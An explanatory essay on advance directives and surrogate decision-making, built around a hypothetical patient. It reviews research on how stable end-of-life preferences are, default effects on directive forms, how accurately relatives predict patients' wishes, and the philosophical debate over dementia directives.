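If the notes show that the will-writer brought up charity, the trial gives a rough idea of how much that influenced the decision to give. In the baseline period, about 4.5% of parents left money to charity without being asked. The plain question added an estimated 0.4 percentage points, so if it put nobody off, only about one in twelve of the parents who gave after hearing it did so because of it. Asking about causes they were passionate about added an estimated 3.1 points, which by the same reasoning means about two in five gave because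 of the question. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a parent who left something to charity after a plain question would probably have done so anyway.

The size of the gift is more doubtful. Among parents who left charities a share of what remained after other bequests, those who heard the more emotional question left a share about 30 percentage points larger than those who heard the plain one. This estimate comes from fewer than a hundred wills, including those of childless clients. Ruth's third is also high by American standards, since James and Routley report that most people in the United States who leave anything to charity leave less than 10% of their estate. Her son might have good reason to believe she wanted the hospice to have something, but much less reason to be sure she would have chosen a third if the will-writer had worded the question differently.

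## Advance directives: do people keep to what they wrote?

Ruth's advance directive was seven years older than her will. The directive was a good guide to what she wanted on Thursday only if she had understood the choice when she signed it and her wishes had not changed since.

### The living will and its critics

The American lawyer Luis Kutner proposed the living will in 1969 so that healthy people could refuse treatment in advance, in a document modelled on an ordinary will. California gave such documents legal force in 1976, and other states followed. In 1990 Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act, which requires hospitals and other medical institutions to tell patients about advance directives. The effect on care was disappointing. In SUPPORT, a trial published in 1995, trained nurses told doctors in five American hospitals about seriously ill patients' wishes and chances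 of survival. These patients spent no less time in intensive care than others and were in no less pain.

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argued that living wills had failed and that nobody could fix them. They used "living will" to mean written treatment wishes, not the appointment of a decision-maker. They listed five things that must happen for living wills to work as public policy, and collected evidence that each often doesn't happen.

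| What has to happen | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|
| People write a living will | About 18% of Americans had one. In one study all the dialysis patients thought it a good idea, but only 35% had done it |
| They know what they will want | Almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed, over periods as short as two years |
| They state it clearly | When Schneider asked people what their living will said, the commonest answer was that they didn't want to be a vegetable |
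| The document reaches those who decide | Of 182 hospital charts for patients with living wills, 26% recorded the directive accurately and 16% contained it |
| Those people understand and follow it | In one study, a quarter of patients received care that conflicted with their living will |

Better forms have not solved the third problem. Early living wills were too general to apply to a particular illness. Detailed questionnaires replaced them, but these asked about more situations than most people could understand. Next came the "values history", in which people describe their beliefs and leave others to work out what follows. Fagerlin and Schneider think this produces platitudes. They argue that wills for property work better because most people have few possible heirs and lawyers have spent centuries refining the wording.

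Even a clear directive may be applied too late to make a difference. Joan Teno and colleagues, whose research Fagerlin and Schneider cite, found no evidence that doctors deliberately ignored directives. But doctors and families did not think a directive applied until the patient was "absolutely, hopelessly ill", and by then more treatment looked pointless anyway. The day before death, a typical heart failure patient still appears to have an even chance of living another six months.

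Several of these failures are not evidence about the patient's wishes. A directive left in a lawyer's filing cabinet may still accurately record what its writer wanted. A more recent dispute about advance care planning, the wider practice of discussing and recording wishes for future care, also provides no evidence about those wishes. Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) wrote that early conversations had not improved later care as doctors had hoped, and Morrison told KFF Health News that such planning "doesn't work". Rebecca Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling published a response, and the hosts of the podcast GeriPal later found more agreement between the two sides than they had expected. For Ruth's son, the important item on Fagerlin and Schneider's list is the second, whether people know what they will want.

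### Why studies of stability disagree

For years, research suggested that most people's end-of-life preferences stay the same. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences did not change. One such study, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), gave 85 older people in Granada the same questionnaire twice, 18 months apart, and 86% of them kept the same preferences.

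Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. They reviewed 25 studies published since 2014, covering 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any point, and when a study gave several figures, they used the highest. If 20% of patients changed their minds about feeding tubes and 45% about resuscitation, the review would record 45%. Auriemma and colleagues accepted either the percentage of patients or the percentage of preferences that stayed the same. If Ruth answers ten questions and a year later gives the same answer to nine, 90% of her preferences are stable, but Murali and colleagues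 would count her as unstable.

The newer review also covers where people want to die, which the earlier one left out. Results on how often people change this preference vary widely. According to *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home*, 5 of 298 patients in three English hospices changed their preference, compared with 99 of 125 older people in a home-visiting programme in Baltimore.

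Murali and colleagues attribute earlier findings that preferences were stable mainly to older studies asking people only twice, over short periods. Among the better studies in their own review, the proportion of patients who changed their preferences was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra assessment. The same thing can happen within one study. For *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues asked 104 patients whether they preferred life-prolonging or comfort care. After a month, 81% gave the same answer, but only 68% gave the same answer at every interview over up to three months.

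But more interviews will turn up more changes even if nobody's settled wish has changed, as with the repeated ratings of the will to live. The table compares two invented groups who answer a yes-or-no question. People in the first group have fixed views, but one answer in twenty is out of character, perhaps because of a bad night. People in the second group each have a 10% chance of really changing their minds between one interview and the next.

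| Interviews | Fixed views: ever changed | Fixed views: last answer differs from first | Changing views: ever changed | Changing views: last answer differs from first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 19% | 10% | 27% | 24% |
| 7 | 30% | 10% | 47% | 37% |

A surrogate holding an old directive needs to know how often patients' last answers differ from their first, and the review does not report this. Murali and colleagues did find that longer follow-up made no detectable difference to how many patients changed their answers. This suggests that patients waver rather than move steadily away from what they first said, but only weakly, because the analysis included just 15 studies. The review may also understate change, because a few studies counted patients who dropped out as stable.

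Changes in preference can follow a pattern. Researchers at Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore, interviewed 200 people with advanced heart failure every four months for two years, and 64% changed their preferences. They suggest that patients choose future care according to how they feel on the day. In the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, changes were linked to recent hospital stays, distress and mistaken beliefs about the illness.

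### People who keep a directive for years

People who write a directive might already have firmer views, or writing it might make their views firmer. Auriemma and colleagues found more stable preferences among people who had taken part in advance care planning. But I.M. Matters (2012), a magazine for doctors, describes a two-year study in which nearly half of the patients were inconsistent, and those with directives were no steadier than those without.

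The largest study of people with advance directives is Dutch. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed 5,726 people with directives from 2005 to 2011. Most belonged to a right-to-die association and the others to a Christian patients' association. Every 18 months from 2007, those who had recently experienced an event such as an illness, a death in the family or the birth of a grandchild reported whether it had changed their wishes about the end of life. Each time, about 97% to 98% said their wishes were the same or stronger.

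These people were judging their own consistency, and Fagerlin and Schneider cite research showing that people often fail to notice when their views have changed. Someone who refused antibiotics in 2005 and would accept them in 2011 could sincerely report no change. Van Wijmen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overestimate stability. Their participants were also unusually committed, since only 7% of Dutch people have a directive. The study is good evidence that such people still identify with what they signed, but much weaker evidence that they still want each instruction in it. It would give more reason to trust Ruth's refusal if she had sought out the form herself than if a nurse had handed it to her with the admission papers.

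### Broad priorities and specific treatments

People's reasons for their instructions might change less than the instructions themselves. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) asked 82 frail people aged 65 or over in south London, all recently acutely ill, to rate six priorities from 0 to 4. They asked again after 12 and 24 weeks. Ratings of extending life were stable for 61%. Ratings of each of the other five (quality of life, independence, comfort, supporting people close to them and staying out of hospital) were stable for at least 80%.

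Murali and colleagues, however, found that goals of care were no more stable than preferences about specific treatments. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Etkind and colleagues, who counted a rating as stable if it moved by no more than one point. Most people in their study rated the five broader priorities at 3 or 4 throughout, and they could rate both comfort and independence highly without choosing between them. When participants had to name their single most important priority, 82% changed their answer at least once. Some of the studies in the 2025 review likewise asked patients to choose between living longer and living comfortably. These findings suggest that people go on wanting comfort, independence and their family's welfare, but change their minds about how much of these they would give up for more time.

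A surrogate usually has to make that trade-off. A statement that Ruth valued comfort would not settle whether she would accept a few uncomfortable days on a ventilator for a good chance of going home. The evidence on goals is also thin. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, analysed 39 studies of older people. Of the 48 measurements of preferences, 26 concerned treatments and only four concerned general goals of care.

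Asking people for the reasons behind their wishes may help. In *Same, same, but different?*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) gave 52 Swedish adults, most of them retired, 37 cards with statements such as "To be free of pain". Participants could also write cards of their own. They chose and ranked their top ten, then did it again 5.5 to 12 months later. Typically, six of the ten cards reappeared, whereas random choice would produce fewer than three. One person's highest priority was "To have my teddy bear with me" at the first interview and a right to euthanasia at the second. Yet when the researchers studied 12 participants' explanations, the reasons seemed steadier than the choice of cards, because people sometimes chose a different card for the same reason.

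### What people know when they sign

A stable wish can still rest on a mistaken belief, such as an overestimate of how often resuscitation works. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, surveyed 1,469 people in Switzerland aged 58 or over. They asked how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) outside hospital. The true figure is below 8%, but only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct range, 0 to 25%. Most respondents (65.2%) said they would want CPR themselves, but those who chose the correct range were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it.

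The survey alone can't show that knowledge changes people's minds, since people who already dislike intensive treatment may read more about it. The question also didn't offer an alternative such as comfort care, so refusing may have sounded like asking to be abandoned. But Meier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which most patients declined CPR after hearing the real odds. A request for CPR is therefore weak evidence of a considered preference unless the person knew roughly how often it works.

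The form itself can influence the answer. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, gave real, legally valid directives to 132 people with incurable chest diseases. At random, patients received a form with comfort care already marked, a form with life extension already marked, or a form with nothing marked. They could cross out any choice. The same team later ran a larger trial with 515 patients, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020). These are the percentages choosing comfort care among patients who returned a completed form:

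| Choice already marked | First trial | Larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 77% | 64% |
| None | 61% | 50% |
| Life extension | 43% | 38% |

After the first trial, an investigator explained the experiment to patients and offered to let them change their answers. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports an even stronger effect among Chinese cancer patients. Comfort care was chosen by 16% when the form had no choice marked and by 33% when comfort care was already marked.

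Halpern and colleagues conclude that patients may not hold deep-seated preferences about the end of life. That is true of some patients, and the figures allow an estimate of how many. If nobody chose comfort care merely to defy the form, the gap between the two marked forms is the proportion of patients whose answer depended on which one they received. That was about a third of patients in the first trial and a quarter in the second. The others would have given the same answer on either form. A surrogate can't tell which group a patient belonged to unless the patient crossed out the default, so a crossed-out default is much better evidence of what a patient wanted than one left in place.

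Encouraging people to think harder about life support does not seem to be enough to change their choices. In the trial reported in *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, some seriously ill hospital patients had to answer by instinct and others were encouraged to deliberate, and the two groups' choices did not differ. Perhaps their instincts already reflected their values. Deliberation may also have added little because thinking for longer does not tell anyone what being on a ventilator is like.

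### Imagining a future illness

People with accurate facts would still have to predict their own feelings. They tend to assume they will want later what they want now, even in very different circumstances. Psychologists and economists call this projection bias. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin model the prediction as an average of how the person feels now and how she will actually feel.

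Suppose Ruth had to decide in advance about an operation that would save her life but leave her unable to walk. In good health, she would rate such a life at −4, but after a year of living it she would rate it at +6. If she gives 70% of the weight to her present feelings when she predicts how she would rate it, she expects 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 6 = −1, and refuses. She would accept the operation if that weight were below 60%.

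People who become disabled often come to value their lives more than they expected, which is called adaptation. Fagerlin and Schneider report that healthy people may prefer death to disability, then reject that preference once they are disabled. They quote the writer Wilfrid Sheed, who had polio and cancer: "you'd be amazed at how little you're willing to settle for". *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reports that most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as ventilation in their current health, but fewer would if they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. This is consistent with adaptation but doesn't prove it, because the imagined conditions were also worse.

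One objection is that a person who adapts may have lowered her standards and settled for a life she was right to dread. But someone who has lived with a disability for a year knows things about it that she could only guess at before. While she has capacity, doctors can ask her what she wants. The objection matters more in dementia, where the person may be unable to compare her present life with her earlier standards.

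### When a change of mind is learning

Experience does not always improve a preference. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study of 18 women who attended a natural childbirth class. When active labour began, their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain. After the birth, they shifted again, towards avoiding anaesthesia next time. Discovering how much labour hurts could explain the first shift, but it does not easily explain the second, because the women had not forgotten being in labour. Each preference seems to have suited the state they were in. In another study, people's desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a hospital stay and was almost back to its old level three to six months later.

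A change in preference is more likely to reflect learning if it follows accurate information or first-hand experience and lasts after the pain or fear has passed. Patients who decline CPR after hearing the survival rate have learned something, unlike those who ask for more aggressive treatment because they wrongly think their illness is curable. One study in the review by Murali and colleagues found that patients with a mistaken view of their prognosis were more likely to shift toward aggressive treatment. A change that is likely to pass still matters to a doctor treating a patient who has capacity. A woman in labour who asks for an anaesthetic should get one, although her request is poor evidence of what she would want written down for next time.

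People sometimes change their instructions even though their underlying wish has stayed the same. If Ruth refused ventilation because she dreaded being kept alive with no hope of recovery, she could have accepted it for a treatable infection without changing her mind about anything important.

Some parts of a directive therefore deserve more trust than others. The name of a decision-maker is probably the safest, because choosing one requires no forecast about illness and fits what many patients want. In two large American studies, SUPPORT and HELP, 78% and 71% of patients preferred their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation, though these figures don't show how well relatives predict the patient's wishes. Refusals of treatment are the next safest, since Auriemma and colleagues found them generally more stable than requests for it. But a refusal that a healthy person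 wrote to avoid living with a disability may be affected by projection bias, even if she held it firmly. Ticked boxes about particular treatments are the weakest part, especially if they were already ticked when the person received the form.

An explanation in the person's own words can make any of these more useful. Suppose Ruth had written beside her refusal that a friend had spent his last two months on a ventilator and that she never wanted to die that way. Her doctors would have known that she meant it, and that she was probably not thinking of three days' treatment for pneumonia.

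## How accurately relatives predict a patient's wishes

If Ruth's doctors had decided on Thursday that her refusal of ventilation did not cover a short, treatable infection, they would have asked her son what she would have wanted. Many patients trust their relatives to answer this correctly. In *Substituted judgment* (1991), 87% of elderly patients with chronic illnesses expected their family to represent their wishes about resuscitation accurately, although only 16% had discussed the subject with a relative.

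### How researchers measure accuracy

Researchers test relatives' predictions with patients who can still answer for themselves, because an unconscious patient can't confirm whether a prediction is right. The patient reads descriptions of illnesses and says whether she would want a particular treatment in each. In one scenario, she has been in a coma for months after a stroke and will probably never wake, and she is asked whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. Her relative reads the same descriptions separately and predicts her answers. Accuracy is the percentage of predictions that match.

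David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 of these studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's wishes 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, nor were surrogates more accurate if they had discussed treatment with the patient.

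Accuracy varies widely with the scenario. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, tested 64 families in Switzerland on 24 scenarios, with one member of each family playing the patient. Families predicted correctly about 85% of the time in scenarios where more than two thirds of patients wanted treatment, 70% where more than two thirds refused it, and 60% where opinion was more evenly divided. When in doubt, relatives tended to assume that the patient would want treatment, which improved their accuracy only in scenarios where most patients did.

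Some published accuracy scores also depend on how researchers count "I don't know". Many studies treat an unsure surrogate as having predicted that the patient wants treatment, because doctors normally treat unless someone refuses. *Turning failures into successes* (Johansson and Broström, 2008) criticises this method. If 100 surrogates were all unsure and 60 of the patients wanted treatment, the surrogates would score 60% accuracy, though none of them had predicted anything. *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making* (Spalding, 2021) reviewed 25 studies and found general agreement that surrogates predict poorly, but also uneven methods and results that may not apply widely.

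### Whether a directive or a conversation helps

*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) tested whether reading a patient's directive helps relatives predict the patient's wishes. The study included 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. The surrogates predicted the patients' wishes about four treatments in nine illnesses. One group did this without a directive. The other four groups first read a directive the patient had filled in, which covered either specific scenarios or general values, and half of these surrogates also discussed it with the patient.

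None of the four approaches significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment. If the patient had not written a directive before the study, discussion did make some pairs feel more comfortable and feel that the surrogate understood the patient better. That comfort may be worth having, but it could also mislead, because a daughter who feels surer of her mother's wishes without knowing them better has less reason to look for other evidence.

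The trial does not rule out that conversation helps when it covers the decision relatives later face. Mr H, the man with a progressive nerve disease, had told his wife for years that he never wanted to be on a ventilator, and the doctors then asked her whether he would want one. Most families have to infer the patient's wishes from remarks about something else.

### Relatives' own wishes

When relatives don't know what the patient wants, they often assume it is what they would want themselves, which psychologists call projection. In *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007), husbands and wives misjudged their spouses' wishes 13% of the time in a scenario involving cognitive impairment and 26% of the time in one involving physical pain. They projected in much the same way whether or not they had discussed the subject, and whether or not they held the legal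 power to decide.

Projection, where relatives answer as they would for themselves, can be a sensible guess. If a couple would make the same choice in 70% of scenarios, a husband who knows nothing about his wife's wishes can score 70% this way. Projection is a mistake only if he ignores evidence that she differs from him. But patients and relatives can differ in predictable ways. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 37% of patients and 52% of family members marked living longer as important, while 75% of patients and 59% of family members marked not being a burden. A relative whose answers follow the family pattern will tend to favour more treatment than the patient would.

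A surrogate's values can affect a decision even when the patient has left written instructions. In October 2026, Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published *Surrogate decision-making for older adults with and without dementia* in the journal JAMA Network Open. Nearly 6,000 American adults each read about two unconscious 85-year-olds with a sudden, severe illness, one of whom had dementia. They then recommended what the patient's surrogate should choose. Pieters, in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, the university's account of the research, gives the percentage of cases in which they recommended life-sustaining treatment:

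| What the patient's directive requested | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| No directive | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Comfort care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

The directives clearly affected what respondents recommended, but respondents still failed to recommend life-sustaining treatment 59% of the time when a patient with dementia had asked for it. They recommended it against a request for comfort care 7.6% of the time. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), people who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. In an earlier experiment, *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues found that respondents tended to choose what they would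 want for themselves when the patient's wishes were unclear.

The respondents in the 2026 study were members of the public, not people deciding for their own relatives. They gave recommendations, so the results do not measure how well they could predict anyone's wishes. The descriptions left out the patient's chance of survival and the severity of the dementia, and some respondents may have doubted that the patient had foreseen either when writing the directive. It would still help Ruth's son to ask himself what he would want if he were on a ventilator before he tells the doctors what she would want. If the two answers are very similar, he may be attributing his own wishes to her.

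### What a score of 68% means

A score of 68% should often be compared with the score from always guessing the most common answer, rather than with the 50% expected from a coin toss. If 75% of patients refuse a treatment, a stranger who always guesses refusal will be right 75% of the time. Opinion is that lopsided on some questions. In one American survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

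Researchers can correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when predictions match the answers no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always match. Suppose 75% of patients refuse a treatment and surrogates predict refusal 75% of the time. Then:

- Agreement by chance = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%
- Kappa for an accuracy of 68% = (68 − 62.5)/(100 − 62.5) ≈ 0.15

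If patients' choices and the predictions of them were both evenly split, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 68% would give a kappa of 0.36. In *Substituted judgment*, relatives and doctors agreed with patients between 59% and 88% of the time, but kappa never exceeded 0.3.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates with a crude rule based on what most Americans want. The rule predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. In the same cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than surrogates' overall accuracy of 68%, probably because the comparison used easier scenarios, such as coma or the patient's current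 health. *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) also found that surrogates predicted no better than a rule based on the most common preference. Results like these encouraged researchers to develop the algorithmic predictors now proposed for hospitals.

Relatives and a rule that always predicts the majority's choice can be right about equally often but make very different mistakes. If 75% of patients refuse treatment, the rule is right 75% of the time but wrong about every patient who wants treatment. A group of relatives could be right 68% of the time by correctly predicting the wishes of 74% of the patients who refuse and half of those who want treatment. If Ruth held an unusual view, her son might know it, but the rule would still predict the majority's choice.

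Perfect accuracy is also out of reach, because patients do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose each patient has a fixed view but sometimes gives the opposite answer by a random slip, with probability *e*, and that patients repeat their own answers 80% of the time. Two answers match if both express the patient's view or both are slips:

- (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.8, so *e* ≈ 0.113
- Highest possible average accuracy = 1 − 0.113 ≈ 89%

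Someone who knew every patient's fixed view could not average above 89%, because nobody can predict random slips. The slips also make relatives seem less accurate than they are. If a relative identifies the patient's fixed view with probability *a*, the expected score is 0.887*a* + 0.113(1 − *a*), so a relative who scores 68% is right about the fixed view 73% of the time. But the same correction would raise the stranger's 75% to 82%, so patients' slips do not explain why the stranger does better.

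The 89% limit applies only when the inconsistency is random. If patients really change their minds, a son who talks to his mother often could in principle keep up with every change.

### Why these studies cannot compare statements with behaviour

Every figure so far measures agreement with the patient's own answer, because researchers cannot find out what a patient wants while she is incapacitated. But that answer is a stated preference about an illness she has to imagine, so it has all the problems that affect advance directives. By this standard, evidence from her behaviour is right only when it agrees with her answer, so these studies cannot show that statements are better evidence than behaviour.

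Suppose Ruth had taken part in such a study and refused ventilation in every scenario. Her son predicted she would accept it for a few days, because she had once gone through two painful operations to get back to work. The researchers would have counted his prediction as an error. But if she had refused because she believed nobody comes off a ventilator, his prediction might have reflected her considered preference more accurately than her own answer did.

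*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares this kind of research to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers. The chapter argues that counting correct guesses has distracted researchers from how surrogates actually decide. The philosophers Linus Broström and Mats Johansson state their conclusion in the title of their 2009 paper, *Surrogates have not been shown to make inaccurate substituted judgments*.

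Surrogates could be more or less accurate in real decisions than on the quiz. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that they do worse at the bedside, where they are grieving and have to absorb complicated medical facts. But a doctor can also explain Ruth's particular infection to her son and answer his questions, which could help him predict her wishes better than he would from a printed scenario.

Asking patients who recover could provide a less circular test, because it could show that their written wishes were wrong. Before major surgery, researchers could collect each patient's written wishes, a relative's predictions and a record of how the patient had handled earlier illnesses. Some patients would then unexpectedly need life support and survive, and researchers could ask them whether they were glad to have had it. The test would leave out patients who died, and survivors may be more inclined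 than most to approve of whatever saved them.

### How much leeway patients want to give

Some patients do not want their relatives to follow their instructions exactly. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want dialysis to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway doctors and surrogates should have to override that answer in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway. More recently, 44 care-home residents answered a similar question in *Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning*. Of these, 48% wanted their family or friends to follow their directives exactly, 23% were comfortable with deviations and 20% were uncertain.

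Most of the SUPPORT and HELP patients chose to have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation rather than have doctors follow the patients' own stated preferences. Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, found that patients who did not want resuscitation were more likely than others to make this choice, so even a patient who clearly refuses resuscitation may be willing to let others override that refusal. Willingness to delegate also varies by culture. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* cites research in which most older Korean and Japanese adults preferred to leave medical decisions to their family, while Western patients leaned more towards deciding for themselves or sharing the decision.

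Frey and colleagues asked whether people would have to give up accuracy to get the procedure they liked best. They asked 618 people online and 50 in retirement homes to rank ways of making a decision for an incapacitated patient. Both groups put a surrogate chosen by the patient first, followed by a family discussion and a family vote. They ranked doctors and relatives assigned by law lower, and put a statistical rule last. The 64 families provided accuracy figures for several of these procedures:

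| Who predicts the patient's wishes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surrogate chosen by the patient | 68% |
| Family after a discussion | 71% |
| Family by majority vote | 72% |
| Relative assigned by law | 70% |
| One family member picked at random | 67% |

The differences are too small to be reliable, so a patient loses little accuracy by choosing the person she wants. In the voting analysis, the researchers counted ties, which occurred in 17% of votes, as predictions of no treatment. Counting them as predictions of treatment would have cut the accuracy of voting to 64%.

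Patients may have good reasons to want a chosen surrogate even if they know that person is no more accurate than anyone else in the family. Frey and colleagues suggest that patients hope for someone who will recognise how much their wishes depend on the circumstances. A patient may also care more about who makes the decision than about the decision itself, or want to spare her family the guilt of following an instruction they think is wrong.

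Giving someone leeway is itself a stated preference and needs the same scrutiny as any other. But Ruth was better placed to decide whether to give her son leeway than to give an instruction about ventilation, because she knew him well and had never been on a ventilator. She could judge whether she trusted him without imagining a future illness. By giving him leeway, she would also have allowed for what she didn't know, as a calm and well-informed person might.

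But many patients may give leeway because they overestimate how well their relatives know them. Most of the patients in *Substituted judgment* expected their families to represent them accurately, but few had given them the information they needed. Researchers could tell patients that surrogates are right about two thirds of the time, then ask again how much leeway they want to give them. If a patient withdrew the leeway, her original answer was probably not a considered preference. But she might keep it because she wanted her son to be at peace with the decision, which would mean that this mattered more to her than his accuracy.

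Ruth's reasons for giving her son leeway would also affect how he should use it. If she gave it in case her illness turned out to be treatable, he could accept three days of ventilation for pneumonia but not months of it after a severe stroke. If she gave it to protect him from guilt, he could legitimately consider his own feelings too. Asking her only how much leeway he should have would not tell him her reason.

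Under English law, a valid and applicable refusal binds doctors whatever the family thinks, so it is important to settle this early. Ruth could have given her son more say by signing a lasting power of attorney after the refusal. If it covered the same treatment, it would have overridden the refusal. She could also have limited the refusal to illnesses from which her doctors did not expect her to recover.

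## When a directive conflicts with the person's present wishes

If antibiotics had cleared Ruth's infection, her delirium would have lifted, and she could have told her doctors whether they had been right about the ventilator. People with advanced dementia don't recover this way. Some also seem happy in a condition they once dreaded, and their relatives then have to decide whether to follow the directive or what the person seems to want now.

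### The case of Margo

Margo had dementia, and a medical student remembered her as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known". Dworkin took up her case in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993), which Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, discuss at length. Imagine that years earlier Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. She now has pneumonia, and antibiotics would probably let her go back to enjoying her days. Dworkin's argument implies that her doctors should let her die. It has six premises:

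1. People have experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, and critical interests in living the kind of life they think is good.
2. Critical interests matter more, and others can serve them even after the person has stopped caring about them.
3. The right to autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by their own values.
4. Margo has lost that ability, so the right does not cover her present wishes.
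5. She had the ability when she signed the directive, and she didn't revoke the directive before she lost it.
6. She is still the same person.

On this view, following the directive respects Margo's autonomy and is also best for her, because her critical interests largely determine what is best.

Dworkin argues that autonomy protects integrity, meaning a life that expresses the person's own character and convictions. Many people would say instead that we should let others decide for themselves because people usually know best what is good for them. That would make Margo's directive weak, since she had never lived with dementia when she signed it. Dworkin objects that we also let people act against what they themselves consider their interests. For example, we let people smoke even if they wish they didn't, and we let a patient give up a treatment so that someone else can have it.

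Dworkin thinks a person with mild dementia can still have the capacity for autonomy if her choices are fairly stable and fit the life she has led. She has lost it if her demands constantly contradict one another, however firmly she makes each one. He admits that this view has harsh consequences. If she had refused treatment in an earlier directive, doctors would have to let her die even while she pleaded for it, and treating her out of pity would violate the autonomy she exercised when she wrote the directive.

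Precedent autonomy covers only decisions the person actually made. In one American case, a family persuaded a judge to end a man's treatment by arguing that he had loved physical activity and would not want to live without it. Dworkin accepts such arguments as evidence of what is best for the patient, but he does not treat them as a decision the patient made. So he thinks a single signed refusal can have an authority that forty years of habits lack, even if the habits are better evidence of what the person wanted.

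### Dresser and Jaworska

In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the law professor Rebecca Dresser disagrees, arguing that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Dresser thinks a patient's interests depend on the patient's present capacities. Margo can't feel humiliated by a loss of dignity that she doesn't understand, and no decision made today can change her past. Dworkin replies that critical interests don't depend on feelings. A father wants his children to do well, whether or not he hears about it. The example shows that Margo's earlier wishes can still matter, but not that they matter more than her present happiness.

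Dresser also doubts that people know enough when they sign a directive. Her slides, *Advance Care Planning*, list barriers to informed choice and people's limited ability to predict their quality of life with dementia. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), people usually live for many years after a diagnosis, and doctors and carers say patients often adapt. If Margo thought dementia meant constant misery, her refusal is poor evidence of a considered preference. But this objection doesn't apply to someone who knew she might be content and refused treatment anyway.

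The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's approach but thinks he requires too much of patients before their current values can guide their care. In her entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she separates the ability to hold values from the ability to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still believe that family matters but be too forgetful to arrange a visit, which her surrogate can do for her. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska argues that such a patient's current values should guide her care, even if she once cared more about independence. The patient needs only to think that some things are good, give some reason why, and recognise that she could be wrong, even if she has no view of her life as a whole.

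By this test, Margo's pleasure alone would not justify setting aside her directive. But Jaworska thinks that even a patient who no longer values anything can have an interest in survival that outweighs her earlier wishes. A few years of dementia do limited damage to the story of a life that otherwise went well, whereas death would take everything the patient still has.

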